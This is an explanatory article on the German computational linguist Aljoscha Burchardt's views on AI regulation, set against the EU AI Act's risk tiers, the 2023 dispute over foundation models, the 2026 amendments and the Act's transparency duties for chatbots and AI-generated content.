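# Aljoscha Burchardt on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

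## Who Burchardt is and what the AI Act regulates

Aljoscha Burchardt is a German computational linguist, which means he studies how computers process human language. He works at the Berlin site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), advised the German parliament, the Bundestag, on AI from 2018 to 2020, and hosts a podcast about AI for the public broadcaster ARD. He has also commented on how the state should regulate AI. The main European law on AI regulation is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and which the EU amended in July 2026. Burchardt's remarks on the Act are few and spread over several years. Its text changed during that time, so the date of each remark matters.

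### A career in language technology

Burchardt took his doctorate in computational linguistics at Saarland University and then coordinated a research centre on e-learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's profile *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*. At DFKI he managed the Language Technology Lab, where he worked largely on machine translation. The projects listed on DFKI's staff page *Dr. phil. Aljoscha Burchardt* include QTLeap, which tried to translate at the level of meaning, where languages should differ less than in wording. With Arle Lommel and Hans Uszkoreit he developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for measuring translation quality in which reviewers mark errors and classify them by type and severity. More recently he has worked on a project about how AI affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together after a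 kidney transplant, and co-authored a 2025 paper on fairness in medical AI.

He is also deputy spokesperson of DFKI in Berlin, according to the learning platform KI-Campus (*Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*). His opinions are therefore easy to confuse with his employer's, but a DFKI position paper is not evidence of what he thinks.

Burchardt and the ARD journalist Nadia Kailouli started the podcast *KI – und jetzt?* ("AI – and now?") in 2023. The broadcaster rbb produces it with DFKI, so Burchardt's employer helps to make the programme in which he explains AI to the public. Each episode covers one application, such as quality control in a factory or the search for abuse images in police data, with a guest who knows the field. Regulation comes up often. The episode of 7 December 2023, two days before the EU institutions agreed on the AI Act, was about which sensitive areas need rules set by politicians.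 The guest was Kirsten Rulf, a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group. The episode descriptions list the topics discussed but don't specify which host or guest held which view.

### The Enquete Commission

Burchardt was one of 19 outside experts who sat with 19 members of the Bundestag on its Enquete Commission on AI. An Enquete Commission studies a subject and advises parliament, but passes no laws. Burchardt described the commission the day after its opening session in autumn 2018, on a conference panel with the computer scientist Constanze Kurz and the doctoral researcher Karen Ullrich. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich, 2019) is the printed version of that panel.

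The parliamentary groups chose the experts, and the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a market-liberal party then in opposition, proposed Burchardt. On the panel he said that he belonged to no party and sat on the commission as a scientist, answerable to himself. He volunteered that he often agreed with the Greens on substance, though not on their demand that every session be public. He argued that politicians sometimes had to be able to show where they stood, and said he wanted to be able to speak as a scientist without his boss watching on television. He made the remark lightly, but it suggests that he may be more guarded in his public statements.

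The Bundestag's June 2020 membership list, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists Burchardt as the FDP's full member in two of the six project groups. One dealt with the economy, including industry, finance and services, and the other with media, including social media, the formation of opinion and democracy. It also lists Antonio Krüger, a member of DFKI's executive board, for the Christian Democrats in the groups on health and on work. That two parties nominated people from the same institute is a reason not to infer much about either man's party views from his nomination.

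The commission and its project groups met 94 times, according to INPUT Consulting (2020), a non-profit consultancy in Stuttgart. On 28 October 2020 the commission presented a report of some 800 pages. Writing about the report in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), the Social Democrat member René Röspel said the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. According to the Bundestag's interim summary *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the economy group had earlier discussed "sandboxes" in which companies could quickly try out ideas, shared data spaces and support for start-ups, and a minority wanted the state to fund only AI that serves the common good. None of this can count as Burchardt's own opinion, and none of it was a response to the AI Act, since the European Commission published its first draft half a year after the Enquete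 Commission had finished.

### Who pays for DFKI

DFKI's *Company Profile* describes the centre as a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. On the 2018 panel, Burchardt said that it receives no basic funding and has to raise all its money from grant programmes and industry contracts. He added that it is not allowed to pay its staff better than ministry officials, while Silicon Valley trades the leading names in AI like football stars. He wished for an education and research budget on the scale of the defence budget. Kurz had just pointed out to the audience that Burchardt's nodding at a call for more research money was not very surprising, given how his institute is funded.

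Some of the companies that the AI Act regulates are also part-owners of DFKI. In *DFKI*, the institute's partner RICAIP, a research centre for industrial AI, lists BMW, Volkswagen, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, Intel and Google among the shareholders and says that their presence determines the focus of the institute's research. Readers may fairly keep this in mind when Burchardt warns of burdens on companies, though DFKI's funding doesn't show whether any particular argument of his is right. DFKI also receives money from the European Union, which made the law, so its financial interests don't all lie with the companies.

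### How the Act sorts AI

The Act takes a risk-based approach, imposing stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, explains in *AI Act der Europäischen Union* that the law has four tiers.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans the practice. An example is social scoring, in which someone rates people's social behaviour using data from an unrelated context.
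- **High risk.** The system must meet strict requirements before it goes on the market. Software that evaluates job applicants' CVs belongs here.
- **Limited risk.** Transparency obligations apply. The provider of a chatbot, for instance, must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** There are no special duties. Most AI falls into this tier, including AI in video games.

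Most of the law's text concerns high-risk systems, such as CV-screening software. A company that wants to sell such software has to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life and keep that analysis up to date. Its training data must be representative and as free of errors as possible. It has to write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logs, and give a human the means to oversee the system and stop it. The company then assesses whether the product conforms to the Act. It may do this itself for CV-screening software, but an outside testing body has to take part for some other systems. The company then registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If the system changes fundamentally, the company has to repeat the procedure. A provider can avoid these requirements if it concludes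 that its system poses no significant risk despite serving a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, but it must still document that judgement and register the system.

The AI Act assigns these duties according to whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. In an example from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a company that develops a language model is the provider, and a public authority that uses it as a chatbot for citizens' enquiries is the deployer. Someone who uses AI privately is neither. Providers have the heavier duties, but a deployer can become a provider. If a firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for selecting job applicants, it takes over the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider then has to supply documentation, information on known weaknesses and access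 for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion.

Large language models fit badly into a scheme that sorts AI by its use, because the same model can write poems or rank job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply regardless of how the models are used. Providers must document how they trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. Plattform Lernende Systeme reports that critics consider the amount of computation alone a poor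 measure of danger.

A single product can fall under several of these rules at once. The general-purpose rules cover the model behind a chatbot, and the transparency obligations cover the chatbot itself. If someone builds a hiring tool on the same model, that tool falls under the high-risk requirements.

The Act does not cover military AI or systems used only for research and development. Much of DFKI's laboratory work should therefore be exempt, but products that industrial partners later sell based on that work are not. Fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

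### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Burchardt warned about the draft in September 2023, in the middle of these talks. The rules for what negotiators then called foundation models remained in dispute almost to the end. The institutions reached agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

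The Act's duties were to begin in stages, with most of those for high-risk systems starting on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union changed that schedule, and it also amends and in places simplifies the Act. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the law appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

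In the preamble, the Parliament and the Council explained that the technical standards setting out how companies could meet the requirements were late, as were the national authorities and testing arrangements. They wrote that this had resulted in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The concession matters for assessing earlier complaints about bureaucracy, but it is limited, because the legislators blamed missing preparation for much of the burden and kept most of the high-risk requirements while moving the dates.

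### What applies in December 2026

| Applies from | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original list of banned practices; duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI (softer since July 2026) |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency obligations in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of AI output by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
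| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency obligations are in force, although providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk requirements, which involve the most paperwork, are not yet in force. Legislators gave companies 16 more months to comply for listed uses and another year for regulated products. They also removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission is to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

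The 2026 amendments also relaxed one existing duty. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support such knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The law became stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system whose purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such results from them and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Using any AI system for these purposes is also illegal.

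The postponement has a lasting effect because the high-risk requirements will not apply to a system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type are also exempt. A company that launches its CV-screening software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

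## Paperwork for chatbots and the dispute over foundation models

On 13 September 2023, three months after the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the draft AI Act, Burchardt warned that the law could burden businesses that wanted to use ChatGPT. If things went "really badly" with the legislation, he said, a simple customer dialogue through a chatbot would bring "a boatload of documentation and information requirements that will stifle any innovation". His warning appeared in *AI Act* (2023), a feature by the journalist Lilo Berg for the German news service Table.Media.

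Burchardt was describing a bad outcome that the continuing talks could produce. He did not say that the draft already had this effect or that the EU should drop the law. Table.Media's introduction to the feature included wider demands, such as fewer requirements for professional and private users and a bolder approach to risk, but it attributed them to unnamed "leading German experts", so they are not evidence of Burchardt's own position. The remark is known only from Table.Media's English version, and no public statement by him on foundation models from June 2023 to early 2024 has been found. DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, had made a similar point a year earlier in Visser's interview *Antonio Krüger* (2022), saying that the Act could make Europe a global pioneer but that regulation must not stifle innovation.

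### Why general-purpose models were hard to regulate

Burchardt's worry was well founded, because general-purpose models do not fit a law that sorts AI by its use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain that developers of older machine-learning systems needed new labelled data and a new model for every task. One model that found brain tumours in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. Legislators can assign such a system to a risk tier based on its purpose, but this does not work for a foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

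The Commission's 2021 proposal did not address this problem in detail. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Muller (2023) reported in written evidence to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, that the proposals then in circulation ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it its own legal status.

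The law could hurt small companies either by classifying language models as high-risk or by ignoring them. If it treated a model as high-risk because somebody might use it to select job applicants, the requirements could spread to every harmless product that ran on the same model. If it ignored the model, the companies building on it would have to answer for its faults, even though a company that only buys access does not know what data the developer used and cannot retrain the model. Paperwork also burdens small firms more, because a document costs about as much to write for a hundred customers as for a million.

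Some lawyers and researchers concluded that the law should not regulate the models themselves. The EDV-Gerichtstag (2023), a German association for law and computing, put online slides from a December 2023 talk by the lawyer Rolf Schwartmann that set out the arguments for that option. The arguments are that rules for base models do not fit a law organised by application, and that nobody can train a model so that it never produces anything unlawful. The slides also compare the model to a hammer, whose manufacturer is not responsible if someone uses it as a murder weapon. The comparison works for deliberate misuse but less well for defects in the model itself, such as a bias from the training data, since a manufacturer is responsible for a hammer whose head flies off.

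Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, made a more careful version of the argument in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), the transcript of a press briefing. He called generative AI an enabling technology, one that people develop so that others can build on it. A state that bans or permits the technology therefore bans or permits a range of applications, good and bad. Ommer welcomed the negotiators' growing attention to fields of application, but he still feared that the remaining grey areas would protect large companies from competition, because they can handle unclear rules while smaller companies find the risk too high. Burchardt's warning is strongest as a concern about who can cope with a broad and vague law.

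### The dispute in the trilogue

Parliament wanted to regulate the whole chain from the model to the finished product. Its text of June 2023 defined foundation models and placed duties on their makers whatever the models were later used for. Makers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, examine their data for bias, test their models, document them for companies building on them, and register them in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of copyrighted training material. According to Gstrein and colleagues, the reasoning was that developers could then correct a problem such as language bias early, regardless of the final application. The text had no size threshold, so a small developer's foundation model fell under the same article as OpenAI's.

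The lawyer Innocenzo Genna writes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024) that the Council had preferred lighter rules at first, with stricter ones possible after further analysis by the Commission. The two institutions also used different legal definitions, which made it hard to tell how much their positions differed.

In autumn 2023 Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time, sought a compromise that would place stricter duties only on the most powerful models. The talks broke down on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, the political scientist Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Bareis attributed the move to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.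 In *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing also saw domestic AI companies behind the move and warned that it could endanger the whole law. The three governments wanted to protect European companies that were trying to catch up with American ones. Bareis objected that their plan had no outside checks or penalties, and asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

The Commission then offered a weaker text that kept the tiers, and the negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. The deal set basic duties for every general-purpose AI model, the term that replaced "foundation model", and additional duties for models with systemic risk. Some governments remained unhappy and, according to Genna, considered reopening the talks, which was a real threat because as few as four member states can block a decision in the Council. The member states' representatives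 approved the text on 2 February 2024.

The self-regulation camp got part of what it wanted. Companies may help write codes of practice and use them to show that they meet their obligations. Unlike in the November proposal, the obligations are set by law, and a company that ignores a code still has to meet them.

The negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that Spain had first suggested. Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, argued for 10^24, a tenth of the final figure, in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), the transcript of a briefing on 7 December, while the last trilogue was still running. He expected Spain's figure to exclude GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day. The threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can exempt a model above it or include one below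 it. Genna found the underlying definition close to circular, because a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it has these if it matches the most advanced models. That gives the Commission wide discretion over who has the extra duties.

### The case for duties on model makers

Supporters of binding rules also claimed to be protecting small companies. Bareis argued that the German, French and Italian plan would move the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and small firms that use their models. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the same point at the December briefing, comparing the plan to forcing every household to install a filter while leaving lead in the mountain spring that supplies them. Wachter also drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about unpredictable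 uses, saying that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can foresee the risks, it should be treated as high-risk.

Daniel Privitera, who heads the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA) in Berlin, wanted strict rules only for the strongest models. In Visser's interview *AI Act* (2023), two weeks before the deal, he argued that Europe would harm itself if it let developers in the United States write their own rules. His position partly overlaps with Burchardt's warning, since a law focused on a few powerful models need not burden a shop that uses a chatbot. After the deal, his colleague Philip Fox wrote in Table.Media's *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023) that the two tiers would benefit European start-ups without harming companies such as Aleph Alpha.

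Hacker preferred binding rules to self-regulation because a company can simply leave a voluntary scheme, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter. He also defended the cost of such rules, citing a calculation by the non-profit The Future Society. It put the cost of developing a top model at about 60 million euros and the cost of complying with rules like Parliament's at about 1 per cent of that, or some 600,000 euros. Hacker considered this proportionate and thought that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could bear it too, because the rules largely required what careful developers did anyway. The estimate covers only expensive models, though. The same sum would be a much larger share of a small model's budget, which is an argument for a threshold.

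Placing duties on model makers does not remove all duties from the companies that use their models. Wachter wanted rules for both, because a company can build a dangerous application on a sound model. The maker can spare its customers the work that only it can do, such as documenting the training data. During the negotiations, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), whose members include many small businesses, wanted model makers to keep some responsibility but did not want them overregulated. The digital industry association Bitkom (2023) thought the December deal went too far on generative AI and would hold companies back.

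### A retailer's chatbot under four versions of the law

Burchardt's example can be checked against the Act. Suppose a small online retailer buys access to a large language model, connects it to its delivery information and puts a chatbot on its website, under its own name, to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Under the Act, the retailer is both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, but another company is the provider of the model.

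| Version | Retailer's duties | Model maker's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Council text, December 2022 | Make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious | Meet adapted high-risk requirements once the Commission has specified them, unless the maker rules out all high-risk uses |
| Parliament text, June 2023 | Give the same notice, with further details where relevant, such as whether a human oversees the system; take measures to ensure staff know enough about AI | Reduce risks, test, document and register every foundation model; summarise copyrighted training material |
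| AI Act, 2024 | Give notice; mark generated text in a machine-readable way; ensure staff know enough about AI | Provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; carry out safety duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Amended Act, 2026 | Give notice; mark generated text; take measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Same main duties, with a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office |

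The model developer's duties changed far more across the four versions than the retailer's. None of the versions would have required the retailer to compile a high-risk system's technical file or have the chatbot certified. Parliament's text, the strictest, would have added some information for customers, but it placed the thorough paperwork on the model's developer.

This retailer therefore avoided the bad outcome that Burchardt described. In *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, the law firm Law & More calls disclosure the core obligation for most customer-service chatbots since August 2026 and describes it as easy and inexpensive to meet. A firm that sells legal advice has little reason to play down a legal burden, which makes its assessment somewhat more credible. The marking duty is more technical, but the model maker can build the marking into the model. The retailer still has to follow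 data protection law when customers type in their names and addresses, as it would without the AI Act.

The Act's original requirement on staff knowledge of AI gives Burchardt some support, because it applied to even the smallest company using AI at work. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the German text of the amending law, the legislators explained that they had softened the requirement because strict obligations did not suit every provider and deployer and created extra compliance work, especially for smaller companies. They also extended some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones, because growing firms face similar administrative problems after passing the size limit.

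The chatbot may also become a high-risk system if the shop lets customers pay in instalments and uses the chatbot to help decide who is creditworthy. The retailer would then face the documentation, testing and registration that Burchardt had in mind, from December 2027. Adapting the language model is less likely to bring new duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes over the model maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and any small shop would use far less.

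### What companies say about the burden

The most detailed German evidence on how much work companies face in practice comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. The researchers carried out 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose civil society organisations and companies of different sizes, including both providers and deployers of AI. They recorded and transcribed the conversations and grouped the answers by theme.

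Most participants supported the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Companies also liked matching duties to risk, but many could not tell which risk tier their own products belonged in. They consistently named documentation among the heaviest burdens. The forklift manufacturer Jungheinrich spoke of having to write 20 or 50 documents and keep them up to date. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90 per cent of one required assessment overlapped with existing banking requirements. A medical software company said that a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its chief technology officer.

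Other respondents took the opposite view. Empion, which makes hiring software and therefore expects to fall under the high-risk rules, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said it had always regarded documentation as part of good engineering. Civil society organisations complained that the public would see too little of the documentation. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, found it hypocritical that businesses had contributed to delays and then cited them as a reason to reopen the law.

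The interviews are also relevant to the argument about model makers. Jungheinrich described a chicken-and-egg problem in which the provider cannot give a deployer all the necessary information because it does not know what the deployer will do with the system. BMW asked who would be responsible for a heavily modified model's copyright compliance and cybersecurity when only the original developer has the relevant knowledge. The 2023 compromise assigned duties to both ends of the chain, but companies in the middle still found the boundary unclear.

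Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are or what they cost. Because the high-risk rules were not yet in force, many of the answers were expectations. Retail is not among the sectors that the researchers list. The study also had support from the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), an industry group. Robert Kilian, one of the study's three authors, prepared a statement for the association in March 2026, which stressed that companies often have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department (KI Bundesverband, 2026). Hacker's part in the study partly offsets this industry link, since he had defended binding rules for foundation models. But at the briefing with Ommer in January 2024, he had also said that the Act's costs would be a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies in high-risk fields, and that overlaps with existing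 laws would create needless bureaucracy. The interviews fit that narrower criticism better than a general complaint about chatbots.

They do contain one finding that also applies beyond high-risk systems. Tiplu, a German medical software company, sells a tool that uses a language model to help write medical letters and is not itself a medical device. Some customers still required in their tenders that the product meet all legal requirements that might apply now or in the future. Others in the study reported that small clients hesitated to use AI because they did not know what the law allowed. A retailer could give up on a chatbot for the same reason, even though its legal duties are light.

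## Limits on use, trust and the labelling of AI content

Burchardt has also talked about limits on AI, though less concretely than about chatbot paperwork. On the 2018 conference panel, he said the members of the Enquete Commission were to educate themselves together, work out what they were talking about and ease some of people's fear. They were also to look for opportunities and for "No-Go-Areas", because there were international examples that "we" did not want to follow. He names no country or application at this point in the printed discussion by Burchardt and colleagues. Since he was explaining the commission's task, the remark shows little more than that he accepted the idea of forbidden uses.

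### Forbidden uses and the question of power

The AI Act has since banned social scoring, AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them serious harm, and facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as the search for a kidnapping victim.

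The list is short because the Act allows most sensitive uses under conditions. Software that marks exams or helps decide on promotions, for example, is classed as high-risk, and companies may sell it if they meet the requirements. The lawyer Rolf Schwartmann described the ban on social scoring as stricter than this in *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a 2025 collection of interviews from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. He said the ban meant that teachers rather than robots would grade pupils, and that people rather than machines would promote and dismiss employees.

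The Act does not cover weapons. When Kurz asked on the panel whether the commission would discuss military research, Burchardt could not yet say. He said DFKI had decided not to do "warlike" research, though it might help with rescue and clearing up afterwards. But he added that others would develop such systems, so one had to keep up with what they were doing and how to defend oneself.

Karen Ullrich, answering Kurz rather than Burchardt, wanted the commission to look at power. She said companies had been competing for talent, patents and knowledge since 2012, and that the two big players were American firms such as Google and Facebook, and China. She asked whether society should hand all the power to a state or to companies, and where the middle way was. She called this one of the central questions and thought people should have asked it five years earlier. She saw public money as part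 of the answer, because large companies paid her colleagues five to ten times as much as her university did. She also wanted lawyers to settle who is responsible when a system fails and who owns a model trained on other people's data.

The Act deals with only part of this. It places extra duties on the makers of the most capable models but does not stop a few companies from owning those models. Preventing that is a matter for competition law and research funding. A ban on social scoring protects people from one abuse of power, but a country that fully enforces it can still depend on foreign companies for its AI.

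### Smaller models and energy use

In 2018, Burchardt hoped that Europe could build a different kind of AI. He said Germany would not produce another Facebook or Google, but he did not think the race in AI was over. He thought machine learning that needed huge amounts of data was solving the easiest problems. Older methods had tried to put knowledge into the machine directly, and he saw no reason for a computer to learn the laws of nature from data when people already knew them. He imagined systems that needed less data, were more transparent and met European ethical and data protection standards. He admitted that this might sound scientifically naive.

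The technology has largely moved towards more data and more computing power, not back to the knowledge-based methods he expected to return. His hope about standards has held up better. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points to Apertus, a Swiss language model with an open training process whose developers took copyright into account from the start. Apertus shows that developers can build such standards into a large language model, but it was still trained on very large amounts of text, so it does not support his expectation about knowledge-based methods.

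He returned to the subject in his own interview in the 2025 collection, this time starting from energy. He argued that most people have a sense of how much energy a bath or a car journey takes, but not of how much digital services use. They do not realise how much water and electricity it takes to stream a film while cooking, he said, and have not learned to record or judge that use. He thought that using AI, like building roads, would sometimes be justified and sometimes not. The foundation's introduction places him between critics of AI's resource consumption and those who expect AI to save more resources than it uses.

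Burchardt advised asking whether a task needs a large model at all, since an ordinary search may be enough. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had made smaller models out of a large one. He also criticised Europe for following the American belief that more is better. He did not think large data centres were wrong in themselves, but said they were at first only a stimulus programme "for Nvidia and concrete" and that Europe also needed data, talent and customers.

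The Act requires some of the measurement he wanted. Its Annex XI makes providers of general-purpose models document the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. However, providers have to give this documentation only to the authorities, and only on request. The separate information they must give companies that build on the model need not include energy use, and providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A small firm choosing between two chatbots therefore still cannot compare their electricity use, which is the kind of everyday judgement Burchardt was talking about.

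In the interview, he also made one of his few direct remarks on the Act. He said a more differentiated view of how AI systems are built would help people get away from a "monolithic perspective", which he said could also be found in the Act. He wanted Europe to have some large models of its own and small ones built for particular purposes.

This is too harsh as a description of the whole law. The Act distinguishes between uses, and its rules for general-purpose models exclude many small ones. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, those rules apply roughly from 10^23 computing operations in training, and only to models that can handle a wide range of tasks. The developer of a small model that only sorts invoices has no duties under them. The criticism fits the high-risk rules better. A compact model that ranks job applicants must meet the same requirements as a giant one, even if its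 developers can explain its results far more easily. Supporters of the Act can reply that a rejected applicant suffers the same harm either way. The simpler model should also be cheaper to document, so equal treatment may cost its developer less than it first appears.

### The term "trustworthy AI"

In June 2026 Burchardt was a guest on Digdeep, a German-language podcast by the researcher Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn. The episode was about whether Europe still had anything to say about AI. According to the summary in *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), published by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), he questioned the common term "trustworthy AI" and raised the more basic question of what role AI should play in society. He argued that AI mainly exposes existing weaknesses in administration, business and healthcare. He saw an opportunity for people and machines to work out better solutions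 together instead of digitising old processes, and he was optimistic about Europe. The summary does not give his reasons for questioning the term.

An expert group appointed by the Commission made the term "trustworthy AI" prominent in European policy in 2019 with guidelines under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Article 1 of the Act lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's aims. One can object that trust belongs between people, who can keep or break a promise, while software is only more or less reliable at a given task. A translation program, for example, may be reliable for weather reports but poor for contracts. Calling it trustworthy could encourage users to stop checking its output where they need to. Defenders can answer that the word is shorthand for testable qualities such as accuracy and security, and that the Act's duties do not depend on it.

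Burchardt's question about the role of AI is harder to settle under the Act, because apart from its bans, the Act covers whether a system is safe enough for its purpose but not whether the purpose is worth pursuing. A public authority could buy a compliant system to process a form that it ought to abolish. *Prompte Redaktion*, a 2025 white paper on AI in German newsrooms by Burchardt, Schmeier and Schmitt, gives media companies similar advice. It recommends that they examine their workflows critically before introducing AI, because the hope that AI will fix existing problems will mostly be disappointed.

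The law's restraint has a good reason, though. If companies had to prove to an authority that each use of AI was worthwhile, they would face far more paperwork than Burchardt feared in 2023. Managers, voters and parliaments can ask whether a use is worthwhile, as Burchardt does, without a legal procedure.

### Why one fairness rule may fail

People expect trustworthy AI to be fair, and research that Burchardt co-wrote shows why fairness is hard to put into a general rule. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which DFKI lists as the work of Burchardt and 12 co-authors, was presented in Vienna at a workshop on gender bias in language processing. The researchers compared how well models performed for different groups of patients on several medical prediction tasks. Performance varied with the patients' characteristics, even where a model did well overall. They argued that developers and hospitals should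 evaluate a model group by group before doctors use it. The paper is about medical models and is not a statement by Burchardt on the AI Act.

An average can hide the problem. Suppose a model looks for a complication that affects 100 patients, 90 from a large group and 10 from a small one. It finds 81 cases in the large group and 6 in the small one. Its overall detection rate is 87 per cent, but it misses four of the ten cases in the small group.

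Requiring equal detection rates would not solve the problem either. A model could find 80 per cent of ill patients and raise false alarms for 10 per cent of healthy patients in both groups, and so treat the groups equally by those two measures. But if the illness affected 20 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other, the alarms would be less reliable in the second group. Among 1,000 patients in the first group, the model would raise 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two in three would be right. Among 1,000 in the second, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so fewer than one in three would be right. Patients in the second group who got an alarm would therefore be much more likely to undergo a needless examination. Changing the alarm threshold for one group would make the alarms more equally reliable, but the detection rates would then differ.

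Which error matters more depends on the illness and the treatment, so a legislator cannot decide this once for all of medicine. A patient may lose a transplanted kidney if its rejection is missed, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

The Act sets no numerical standard of fairness for high-risk systems. Providers must examine their data for possible bias, and their instructions must, where appropriate, describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. The second duty comes close to the group-by-group evaluation that the paper recommends, but the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument about when it applies.

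### Who must disclose, mark or label AI content

Article 50 sets transparency obligations, most of which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The law firm Härting divides these obligations into five duties.

| Subject | Who is responsible | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and voice bots | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| AI-generated output | Provider | Mark it in a machine-readable way, for example with a watermark | The AI only helps with standard editing |
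| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people concerned | Lawful use in law enforcement |
| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A discreet notice is enough for art, satire and fiction |
| Published text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | A human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

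In 2018 Burchardt called Google's telephone assistant, which rang businesses to ask about their opening hours, a silly application "for German souls". He objected that it was pointless and did not mention deception. Under the duty on voice bots, the provider would now have to make sure that the person answering knew a machine was calling.

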